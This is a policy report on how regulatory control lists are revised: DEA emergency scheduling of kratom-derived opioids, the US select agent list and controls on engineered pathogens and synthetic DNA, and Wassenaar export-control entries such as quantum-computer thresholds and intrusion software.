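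On 31 August 2016 the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016) gave notice that the agency intended to put both compounds in Schedule I, which would in effect have banned the leaf. The agency withdrew the notice after receiving many objections, as the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) recounts. So although the DEA maintains that it doesn't have to invite comments, the 30-day wait gives the public a chance to make comments that can change the outcome, as they did in 2016.

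Kratom stayed off the federal schedules, and manufacturers began converting mitragynine into 7-OH and selling it in concentrated tablets, gummies and drinks. Federal health officials are more concerned about these products than about the leaf. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Institute on Drug Abuse has not found that kratom leaves or mitragynine cause the slowed breathing that makes opioid overdoses fatal, but 7-OH does. *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* (Cara, 2026) reports that at least six people died in Los Angeles in September and October 2025 from overdoses linked to synthetic kratom.

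HHS recommended in July 2025 that the DEA list certain 7-OH products. The DEA (2026) announced two notices of intent nearly a year later, on 1 July 2026. One covered 7-OH above a threshold. The other had no threshold and covered three semi-synthetic relatives: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), MGM-15 and MGM-16.

### Listing a drug before anyone sold it

The DEA issued the order on the three relatives first. It took effect on 26 August 2026, more than eight months after the agency notified HHS.

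| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEA notifies HHS; HHS replies | 15 December 2025 to 20 January 2026 | 36 |
| DEA prepares and publishes its notice of intent | 20 January to 6 July | 167 |
| Notice period and order | 6 July to 26 August | 51 |

As with ordinary listings, the longest stage came after HHS had replied. The 30-day wait made up less than an eighth of the total time, so abolishing it would have saved little time. Although the DEA was responsible for most of the delay, it wrote that any further delay would be contrary to the public interest "given the manifest urgency".

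The DEA's evidence differed greatly between the three drugs. MGPI had been in consumer products since 2024. One study the DEA cites found 51 products for sale online, 39 of them chewable tablets and many with fruit flavours. The agency's toxicology programme identified MGPI in at least 56 overdoses, 48 of them fatal, between February 2025 and May 2026. MGM-15, on sale since September 2025, turned up in 17 overdoses, 16 of them fatal, in only three months.

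These figures justify concern, but a drug found in someone who died did not necessarily cause the death. The body can also produce MGPI from 7-OH, so some people who tested positive for MGPI may have taken a 7-OH product rather than MGPI. The DEA mentions this conversion when it explains why laboratories have trouble telling the compounds apart, but not when it presents the overdose count.

Police laboratories had reported MGPI only 19 times, 15 of them in Arkansas. The DEA attributed the scarcity partly to missing reference standards and to laboratories that don't record unlisted drugs. This is plausible, since GAO found the same problems elsewhere. However, under this explanation the number of reports can support a listing but can't weigh against it.

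The DEA had found no evidence of MGM-16 sales. Researchers developed the drug in 2014 as a possible painkiller, and in animal tests it was about 240 times as potent as morphine. It is MGM-15 with one fluorine atom added. The DEA cited an online vendor that advertised MGM-16 for future sale, and it cited a Reddit thread as evidence that people wanted to use the drug. It argued that listing MGM-15 alone would leave a "regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit".

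This was a sensible prediction, given how often sellers of other drugs had made the same small change, but it fits the statute less well. Two of the three emergency factors concern a record of abuse, and MGM-16 had almost none, so the DEA had to rely mainly on the third, risk to public health. The ordinary procedure is better suited to predictions because it also covers a drug's pharmacology and potential for abuse, but Congress left those factors out of the emergency version.

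A wrong decision on MGM-16 would do sellers little harm, because nobody had a business selling it, but companies were already selling MGPI. Rivas (2026), in *Missouri kratom company destroys $10M in products after DEA crackdown*, reports that CBD American Shaman destroyed stock that had cost it about $10 million. The company's owner says it made most of the country's MGPI products. The owner also called MGPI probably the best pain medicine ever, but nobody has tested that claim in a clinical trial.

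### The lawsuit over traces

The August order covered any amount of MGPI. Scientists have not established that the compound occurs naturally in kratom, but storage or processing might produce traces of it in ordinary leaf. The Justice Department said in a press release that it would use its discretion not to enforce the order against incidental traces in botanical kratom, but that this was not a legal exemption. The order did not include this promise.

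The American Kratom Association, a trade group, sued in federal court in Washington the day after the order took effect. It supported the ban on manufactured MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16 but, according to Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares*, asked the judge to find that the order did not apply to compounds occurring naturally in kratom leaf. Asking the court to interpret the order, rather than to strike it down, may have been a way to avoid the bar on review.

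The group's complaint was reasonable. A press release can reassure shopkeepers for now, but a later Attorney General could abandon the policy without changing the order. Meanwhile, anyone selling plain leaf would have to trust prosecutors not to charge them with an offence they might technically be committing.

### Two tests for 7-OH

The July notice on 7-OH set a limit for leaf of 0.05% of dry weight. A processed or synthetic product would be in Schedule I if it contained more than 0.05% 7-OH or more than 1 milligram in total. Officials were not sure that these levels were right, and HHS asked the public to comment on them, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *DEA to schedule 7-OH and related substances*.

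HHS sent the DEA revised advice on 8 October, and the Justice Department announced two new notices the next day. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) describes the notices as an attempt to separate botanical products containing natural traces from other products. The Justice Department and HHS (2026) then announced two temporary orders, which the DEA filed on 4 December.

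The first covers 7-OH and MGPI and is due to take effect on 9 December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026) gives its two tests. A product is in Schedule I if it meets either of them:

- Concentration: it contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram of solid, or per millilitre of liquid.
- Ratio: it contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH by weight.

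If a product also contains MGPI, laboratories add the two amounts for both tests. The table applies the tests to three half-gram tablets that contain no MGPI.

| 7-OH | Mitragynine | 7-OH per gram | Mitragynine divided by 7-OH | In Schedule I? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 mg | 30 mg | 0.8 mg | 75 | Yes, because of the ratio |
| 0.4 mg | 40 mg | 0.8 mg | 100 | No |
| 0.6 mg | 90 mg | 1.2 mg | 150 | Yes, because of the concentration |

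The first tablet stays within the concentration limit but has too little mitragynine. It would also have been in Schedule I under the July version, because it contains 0.08% 7-OH.

The ratio test stops manufacturers from meeting the concentration limit simply by putting 7-OH in a larger product. A 20-gram chocolate bar containing 15 milligrams of 7-OH has 0.75 milligrams per gram, which is under the limit, but the manufacturer would have to add 1.5 grams of mitragynine to satisfy the ratio test.

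For a small dose, adding mitragynine is easier. The second tablet contains 10 milligrams more mitragynine than the first but is otherwise identical, and the addition takes it out of Schedule I. Because mitragynine is active at opioid receptors, the manufacturer would have made the product legal under the order by making it stronger. The July version would have covered both tablets.

Ordinary leaf could also fail the ratio. It passes only if 7-OH makes up less than about 1% of its 7-OH and mitragynine combined. Cara puts natural 7-OH at around 2% of kratom's total alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes both. Leaf with that much would fail even if mitragynine made up all the rest. According to EconoTimes, the DEA describes the natural level as generally less than 2% or only a trace, so most leaf could still pass. Careful sellers will probably have to test their batches.

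The new order replaces the August control on MGPI, so traces of it in leaf will no longer be illegal if the product passes both tests. That gives the trade group much of what it sued for. The other order keeps MGM-15 and MGM-16 in Schedule I in any amount until August 2028. The Justice Department said that falling below the thresholds doesn't make a product safe or lawful, according to *DEA sets temporary Schedule I controls for concentrated 7-OH products* (2026), a local news report. The FDA still holds that nobody may market kratom as a medicine, a food additive or a dietary supplement.

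Replacing the order also lengthened the temporary control of MGPI. The August order would have expired in August 2028, but the new one runs to 9 December 2028, so MGPI will have been under temporary control for more than two years and three months before the DEA needs an extension. The added time was probably a side effect of correcting the threshold. If courts allow it, however, an agency could prolong a temporary control by reissuing the order with different wording.

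### Speed, evidence and review

The emergency power greatly shortens the time between a decision to act and a ban, but it doesn't make the DEA decide sooner. The agency could have used it on bromazolam, a relative of Xanax, and on 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, a relative of ketamine, long before the United States listed them in 2026. Laboratories had reported both in Europe a decade earlier, and the UN had voted to control both in March 2024.

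| Drug | First reported on the market | Control in the United States | Listing lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bromazolam | 2016, in Europe | 2026 | About ten years |
| 2-fluorodeschloroketamine | 2016, in Europe | 2026 | About ten years |
| MGPI | 2024 | August 2026 | About two years |
| MGM-15 | September 2025 | August 2026 | Eleven months |
| MGM-16 | No sales found | August 2026 | None |

The first two lags were less serious than they look, because a drug can be on sale in Europe for years before it matters in the United States. But the Analogue Act was a weak substitute for listing in the meantime, because it compares a new drug only with drugs in Schedules I and II. Xanax and ketamine are in lower schedules, so similarity to them doesn't count.

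The DEA moved much faster on the three kratom relatives, and it was early with MGM-16, partly because it dealt with the drugs as a group. MGM-15 had been on sale for only three months when the agency wrote to HHS about all three. A separate file on each would probably have taken longer.

Acting quickly on thin evidence is easier to defend when the order is temporary, because a mistaken order expires unless officials do more work. But placing a drug in Schedule I hinders the research that might show the order was wrong. Christopher McCurdy, a pharmacy professor at the University of Florida who studies these compounds, told Rivas that he didn't want them sold at gas stations either, but that Schedule I substances are very difficult to work with. He also expected a grey market in products that don't disclose their ingredients.

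Limited review is a more serious weakness, because courts usually test whether an agency's evidence supports its conclusion. Nobody outside the government had to agree that a vendor's page and a Reddit thread showed an imminent hazard. Outside scrutiny might also have reassured people who distrusted the decision. Rivas reports that Senator Ron Wyden has called for an investigation into a possible conflict of interest involving the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin. Mullin, whose department does not include the DEA, had advocated restrictions on 7-OH and reportedly held a stake in a company that competes with 7-OH products.

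Full review before an emergency order takes effect would probably defeat the order's purpose, since eighteen months passed between the DOI proposal and the judge's recommendation. Congress could instead let courts review an order while it remains in force, perhaps within a few months. A seller could then challenge the evidence without first committing a crime.

In the kratom case, public objections led the DEA to drop its 2016 notice, and in 2026 officials asked for comments on the 7-OH threshold and then changed it. That change delayed the order. The July notice would have allowed an order on 7-OH from 5 August, but the December order comes four months later. Cara reports that two University of Mississippi students died in September after taking synthetic kratom. An August order might not have saved them, because shops were already selling products that the FDA considered unlawful. The DEA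 could perhaps have listed the most concentrated 7-OH products in August and settled the limit for leaf afterwards.

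## Periodic review: the US select agent list

An entry on the US select agent list stays until officials remove it, whereas a temporary drug order lapses unless they act. However, a 2002 law requires officials to review the whole select agent list at least every two years. The list had 63 pathogens and toxins in December 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, runs the programme with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). CDC covers threats to people, APHIS covers threats to animals and plants, and they share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals.

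Before a laboratory can register, the FBI runs background checks and inspectors visit. The laboratory needs plans for preventing theft, protecting its staff from infection and responding to accidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors can arrive unannounced in between.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) concludes that the programme has had a positive effect. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. These figures show that inspectors enforce the rules, but not how many accidents or thefts this enforcement has prevented.

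A 2010 presidential order required HHS to designate as Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or similar devastation. Laboratories that hold these agents must have stronger security, a health programme for staff and risk assessments that cover each one.

### Who decides what belongs on the list

CDC explains its criteria for listing an agent in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The law requires HHS to consider how the agent affects people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. HHS can add other criteria, and also considers how easily someone could produce or genetically alter the agent.

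The Agriculture Department applies similar criteria to agents that threaten animals and plants. A 2018 amendment also requires it to consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease more than leaving the agent unlisted would harm animals or plants.

Committees of government scientists review the agents and advise both agencies. APHIS explained in its January 2024 proposal, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), that it doesn't propose adding or removing an agent until its committee recommends the change.

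The criteria cover how useful an agent would be as a weapon as well as how deadly it is. African horse sickness virus kills many of the horses it infects, but APHIS removed it from the list because it needs insects to spread and vaccines exist abroad. CDC moved Nipah virus, which kills an estimated 40% to 100% of the people it infects, into Tier 1, although nine of the ten commenters opposed the change.

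Practical concerns can also outweigh the criteria. CDC concluded that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but kept them in Tier 1 because the toxin is there and laboratories would have struggled to apply different rules to the two.

CDC doesn't always explain its omissions. One commenter asked why the list leaves out H2N2, the influenza subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic. CDC replied that it uses specific criteria and consults experts, but it did not say which criterion H2N2 did not meet.

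### Four reviews in seventeen years

The table gives the dates of the reviews since 2007.

| Review opened | Changes proposed | Final rule | Took effect | Months from opening to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By August 2007 | August 2007 | October 2008 | November 2008 | At least 15 |
| July 2010 | October 2011 | October 2012 | December 2012 | 28 |
| February 2015 | January 2016 | January 2017 | Early 2017 | About 24 |
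| March 2020 | January 2024 | December 2024 | January 2025 | 58 |

The opening dates come from the public notices, such as the one reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (2010) and the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2015). A two-year cycle would have produced eight revised or reconfirmed lists between November 2008 and January 2025, but the agencies completed only three reviews. When one of these ended in 2017, HHS tightened its safety rules but did not adopt the list changes it had proposed a year earlier.

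The public stage of the latest review began on 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. CDC's advisory committee still met seven times between June and December. The agencies then took more than three years to publish their proposals, on 30 January 2024. As with drug scheduling, the longest wait came after the scientific advisers had done most of their work, though the pandemic probably explains part of the delay.

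The agencies also delayed the list changes by combining them with new rules on laboratory safety and reporting. Commenters mostly supported the list changes, but many objected to the other rules. In December 2024 the agencies finalised the list changes alone, to avoid further delay. They removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, and added none.

One of the postponed rules concerns laboratories that find listed agents they didn't know they had, often in samples that former staff left behind. The programme has received at least 100 reports of such discoveries since 2003. CDC was still inviting comments on a standard reporting form until 9 November 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026).

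### Keeping the names current

Some of those forgotten samples were harder to recognise because their labels used obsolete names. Names on the list also go out of date, because biologists reclassify organisms. In the latest review, CDC replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus* to match the official classification of viruses. The entry now covers any virus that biologists place in that genus, so it can include a newly discovered species without another rulemaking.

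Monkeypox shows why a more precise name can be less useful. The virus has two main variants, and CDC has exempted the less dangerous one since 2012. The agency considered listing only the more dangerous variant by name, but common diagnostic tests can't distinguish the two. CDC therefore kept the whole species on the list, and a laboratory that doesn't know which variant it has must treat the sample as a select agent.

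Some toxins are exempt from the rules up to a set limit. CDC doubled the limit for certain conotoxins, which are poisons from cone snails, from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled attacks with different amounts of various toxins. CDC found that conotoxins were about as lethal as other listed toxins with much higher limits.

### A duty to review, but no deadline to finish

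The 2002 law tells the agencies to "review and republish" the list every two years, which seems to require them to finish each review in that time. In its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), APHIS claimed only that it had started the review within two years of completing the last one. The public notice came more than three years after the 2017 rule, so APHIS must have been counting earlier internal work. The January 2024 proposal gives some support for this, since it cites web pages that APHIS staff consulted in October 2017.

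On this interpretation, the law doesn't guarantee a current list. A review can start on time and take another six years, as this one apparently did. If the agencies don't finish, the old list stays in force. Deadlines for each stage, like those the EU sets for assessing new drugs, would be a better remedy than making entries expire, because an oversight could then leave anthrax unregulated.

There was no sign of a new rule in late October 2026. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's public register of rules awaiting White House review, listed 173 items, none of them about select agents. The agencies may have started another review internally, and by APHIS's count they have until about January 2027 to start one. CDC has already deferred several questions to the next review, including whether to divide the list into more tiers.

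### The faster route for SARS chimeras

CDC can add an agent much faster. On 17 November 2021, less than two years after the Covid-19 virus appeared, it listed any chimeric virus made by deliberately adding genes for the disease-causing features of the 2003 SARS virus to the Covid-19 virus. The concern was that such a virus might spread as easily as Covid-19 and cause disease as severe as SARS.

CDC used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It published the final version on 3 March 2023, and by then the control had applied for more than fifteen months. This resembles temporary scheduling for drugs, except that an interim rule has no expiry date to serve as a deadline for the final rule.

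Urgent additions can bypass the periodic review, so its slow pace matters most for removals and corrections. An agent that almost everybody agrees is harmless enough to remove may stay on the list for years.

### Engineered organisms

The chimera entry works somewhat like a generic entry for drugs, but CDC could write it only because scientists had already recognised the danger of combining these two viruses. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that the greatest biological risks come from engineered pathogens that don't yet exist, and that a list of known dangers can't cover them.

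The programme regulates some genetic material, such as DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. During the latest review, one commenter asked CDC to consider controlling partial sequences as well. CDC acknowledged that new technology was making it easier to create dangerous agents artificially and promised to study the risk, but made no change. Another commenter wanted to replace the list with a system based on risk. CDC replied that the law requires a list, so replacing it completely would need an act of Congress.

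### Can officials define danger by genetic sequence?

In its 2010 report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a committee of the US National Academies suggested that officials could instead classify organisms by their genetic sequences. A laboratory would compare a sequence with known genomes to decide whether it belonged to a listed species. This would clarify the boundary of each entry, especially for synthetic or modified organisms close to a listed one.

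But the committee judged that it would not be possible for the foreseeable future to predict from an unfamiliar genetic sequence whether an organism would be dangerous. A gene specifies a protein, and the protein's shape affects what it does. Whether a virus makes people ill depends on the way many such proteins work together inside human cells, and on how the immune system responds. Whether it spreads also depends on how long it survives outside the body and how much of it an infected person sheds. A small error about one protein can make the final prediction wrong.

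Scientists have since made a lot of progress on the early steps. Software can now predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

AI can write working viral genomes, which few people would have expected in 2010. But the researchers still needed experiments to find out which designs worked, and infecting bacteria in a dish is much simpler than causing an epidemic. Predictions about human epidemics are also hard to check, because a decisive experiment would be unethical. The committee's judgement therefore probably still holds for the prediction regulators need most, how dangerous an unfamiliar organism would be to people, but it no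 longer supports the assumption that designing a new virus is impossible.

### Canada's licences

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers the organisms named in its schedules and also unnamed ones that fit its definition of a risk group. An organism's risk group depends on how severe a disease it can cause and how easily that disease spreads. A new engineered pathogen can therefore fall under the law before officials know it exists.

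According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, anyone doing potentially dangerous pathogen research in Canada needs a licence. To get one, an organisation must assess the risks of its research, from planning through to publication or use, and explain how it will control them. Canada also keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens, which are subject to stricter rules.

This covers more than the US list, but it depends on people recognising a risk before they do the experiment. Experts often disagree about how dangerous a pathogen that nobody has made yet would be. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour the Canadian system but think it is probably far from perfect. Its main advantage may be that officials know which laboratories do this work, so they can ask questions even when nothing on the list applies.

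### The new US policy on risky research

The United States has also begun to regulate research based on its possible consequences, but only when the federal government funds it. In July 2026 the White House released a policy that ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". ASPR (2026), the HHS preparedness office, defines this as research that enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous" and could significantly endanger Americans.

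Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a risk-based approach. That slightly overstates the difference, because the previous policy, from 2024, already had a category for pathogens with "enhanced pandemic potential".

Researchers must continuously check their own work for anything the policy covers, and a federal board reviews doubtful proposals before an agency funds them. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An interagency group will consider whether to extend the controls to privately funded work.

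Like effect-based drug laws, the definition gives people limited notice of what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. A researcher can quickly check a list of species, but may have to wait for a board to decide whether an experiment counts as dangerous.

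### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Another way to control engineered pathogens is to check who buys the genetic material. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a screening policy for synthetic DNA and RNA. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Both checks were previously voluntary. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, until about October 2027.

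*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports experts' reactions to a new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency NIST would have enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the policy covers only sequences of 50 bases or more, so someone could try to avoid it by ordering shorter pieces from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop DNA synthesis machines already in use, which the policy does not cover.

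Screening software shares some of a list's limitations, because it mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign the genes for toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The repair was quick and didn't require Congress or a new list entry, but it depended on someone finding the weakness first.

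To see how these controls fit together, suppose a laboratory alters a mild, unlisted animal virus, making it dangerous to people.

| Control | Does it apply? | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US select agent list | No | Whether an entry covers the virus |
| Canadian licensing | Yes | Whether the virus fits a risk group |
| US policy on dangerous research | Only if the work has federal funding | Whether reviewers think the change makes the virus dangerous enough |
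| US synthesis screening | Only if the researchers have federal funding and order long enough sequences | Whether the supplier recognises the danger |

A privately funded American laboratory could therefore do this work outside all three US controls. Its supplier might still screen the order, and Esvelt hopes that companies will apply the new checks to every customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt them too, to keep access to the American market. Congress would have to act to make the checks a legal requirement, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that such a law has already been drafted.

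## Export control lists: consensus at Wassenaar and temporary national entries

Foreign suppliers matter even more for export controls than for DNA screening. If one country stops selling a machine that several others make, the buyer can get it from one of them. Exporting countries therefore try to agree on what to control, and for conventional arms and dual-use items they do this through the 42-state Wassenaar Arrangement.

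Wassenaar's predecessor was COCOM, a Cold War group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, amid efforts to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar and, because the group decides everything by consensus, gained a veto over its list.

### From proposal to national law

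Member governments start each year's revision by submitting written proposals. Their technical experts negotiate the wording over several meetings, and the December plenary adopts whatever no member opposes. For a dual-use item, members are supposed to consider whether non-members also supply it, whether they could effectively control its export, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively.

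Most of the work of reviewing the list is detailed. Brockmann, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, counts 105 national proposals in the 2022 review. Members agreed to adjust entries, including those for lasers and high-performance computers, and created new ones for a type of submarine motor and for supersonic flight technology.

The plenary's decisions become law only when governments write them into their national lists. Countries outside the arrangement can also use its lists, which Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat, called a "public good" in *General Debate Statement*.

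The table shows how long this last step took in four cases. The American dates come from two rules by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). The European dates come from the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* and the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

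| Plenary | National or EU rule | Months between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2011 | US rule published 2 July 2012 | Between 6 and 7 |
| December 2012 | US rule published 20 June 2013 | About 6 |
| December 2024 | EU list in force 15 November 2025 | About 11 |
| December 2025 | EU list in force 20 November 2026 | Between 11 and 12 |

The full listing lag is longer. Suppose a new kind of sensor goes on sale in spring, too late for that year's proposals. A member proposes an entry early the next year, the plenary adopts it in December, and national law follows six to twelve months later. The control takes effect more than two years after the sensor went on sale, even though nobody objected and every step ran on time.

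### Building an entry from numbers

A typical entry on an export control list names a type of equipment and sets one or more thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a separate group of 35 states, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can check both figures without knowing what the buyer intends.

The entry for quantum computers is more complicated because a machine's usefulness depends on both its size and its accuracy. It is based on the number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and on how often a standard operation on two of them goes wrong. On the EU list the entry is 4A506, where 4 stands for computers, A for equipment, and a number in the 500s for an item that the EU controls without the agreement of any international group.

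| Working qubits | Listed if the error rate is no higher than |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 34 | Not listed |
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Listed at any error rate |

A 150-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.15% therefore needs no export licence, but the same hardware would need one if its maker lowered the error rate to 0.1% through better calibration.

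Manufacturers can also use thresholds to work out exactly what they can still sell. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections but the same processing power. Like a drug modified to avoid a ban, the A800 replaced a controlled product, and it was legal for almost a year. The entry failed because it covered only chips that exceeded both limits, and one limit was easy to design around. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection-speed test and based the control on processing power, both in total and relative to the chip's area.

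### The intrusion-software entry

Spyware is harder to define by numbers. Around 2012, researchers found commercial spyware from European companies, including Gamma and Hacking Team, on the devices of activists and journalists. Wassenaar members responded in December 2013 by adding entries for the tools used to create and operate it.

They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and which then does at least one of two things. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the way a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Members didn't list intrusion software itself, because a traveller whose laptop was infected might then have committed an offence by crossing a border. They listed two things around it:

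- systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software
- technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software

The first was aimed at the spyware companies' control servers, but the second covered ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it by writing an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw. Many exploits meet the definition because they get past a protection and make the program run the researcher's instructions. An explanation of how to write one was therefore controlled technology.

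Wassenaar exempts information in the public domain, so under the 2013 wording a researcher could post an exploit online without an export licence but could need one to report it privately to a manufacturer abroad. The exemption therefore favoured public posting over private reporting, which lets the manufacturer fix the flaw before criminals learn about it.

The EU applied the entries from the end of 2014 without much protest. BIS proposed a stricter version on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS planned to refuse most applications for tools that could exploit previously unknown flaws. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a company with an international security team might have needed licences for its own internal messages. Google said it could need thousands of licences,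 perhaps tens of thousands.

BIS received more than 260 comments and said that July it would write a new version. In early 2016 the US government decided the problem was in the Wassenaar text and asked the other members to change it. They made little progress that year but agreed to a correction in December 2017.

| Activity across a border | 2013 wording | After the 2017 correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
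| Selling a spyware control server to a police force | Licence | Licence |
| Publishing an exploit openly | Exempt | Exempt |
| Explaining an exploit privately to the manufacturer | Licence, read literally | Exempt |
| Sharing details of an attack with the people repairing the damage | Licence, read literally | Exempt |

Members also exempted ordinary software updates, which can resemble intrusion software because they change how a program runs. The entry still covers some tools that companies buy to test their own networks by attacking them.

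The effect on researchers is known mostly from individual cases. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because it was difficult to get licences in time. A student at Northumbria University left exploits out of his dissertation, citing the Wassenaar Arrangement and his university's ethics rules. These cases show that people were cautious even where no prosecutor had threatened them. The most important harm would be the warnings that researchers decided not to send, but nobody could count those.

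The entry covered the spyware it was written for, but its effect on sales also depended on national officials, who had to decide whether to allow each one. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to export its spyware to many countries, and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's internal documents exposed its customers.

The drafting went wrong mostly because governments agreed on the text before security researchers had a real chance to comment. Wassenaar's experts negotiate in private, so that chance came only when BIS published its proposal, seventeen months after 41 governments had agreed on the text. By then, a correction needed the consent of all 41. BIS put the corrected entries into US law in an October 2021 rule, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Publishing draft entries before the plenary would have made them much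 easier to correct.

### Russia's veto

Russia invaded Ukraine, another Wassenaar member, in February 2022. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia has since blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2026 that several major proposals had failed since the invasion, including controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

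Some of those proposals might have taken years anyway. Brockmann expected the talks on quantum technology and additive manufacturing to need more time whatever the political situation, and thinks entries for emerging technologies are inherently hard to write without the entries quickly becoming obsolete. The veto has most clearly affected items for which nearly all the other members were ready to accept a text.

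Wassenaar members can't easily expel Russia, because that would take a consensus that includes Russia. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes an alternative called "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would coordinate without Russia. So far they have kept the existing regime and worked around it.

Members of the arrangement still agree on less contentious changes. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems because these no longer had military significance. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair, and members had announced no outcome by 5 December.

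Wassenaar has difficulties with US participation as well as with Russia. SIPRI cites reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The United States was previously a leading member, and members work out the wording of list entries at the experts' meetings.

A consensus rule can also affect entries that members have already agreed on. Some new Wassenaar entries carry a validity note, which makes them expire unless members renew them. In 2022 members removed these notes from the entries for sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. With the notes in place, a single member could have ended those controls by refusing to renew them, whereas now a single member can keep them indefinitely by blocking their removal. An expiry date puts pressure on a national agency such as the DEA to finish its work,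 but in a consensus body it gives any one member the power to end a control.

### National lists and the EU's way round the veto

Governments began to adopt the blocked controls on their own. The United States restricted advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, Japan adopted controls on chip-making equipment in May 2023, and the Netherlands followed that summer. Spain, France, the UK and Canada listed quantum computers in 2023 and 2024, and the United States did so in September 2024. New Zealand added national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing in October 2025, according to the University of Liège (2025).

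The quantum entries in these countries set the same thresholds in almost the same words, because governments were copying a text they had already negotiated. SIPRI points out that Wassenaar provided the forum for those negotiations, even though it never adopted the text. The arrangement had lost much of its ability to decide on new entries but was still useful for drafting them.

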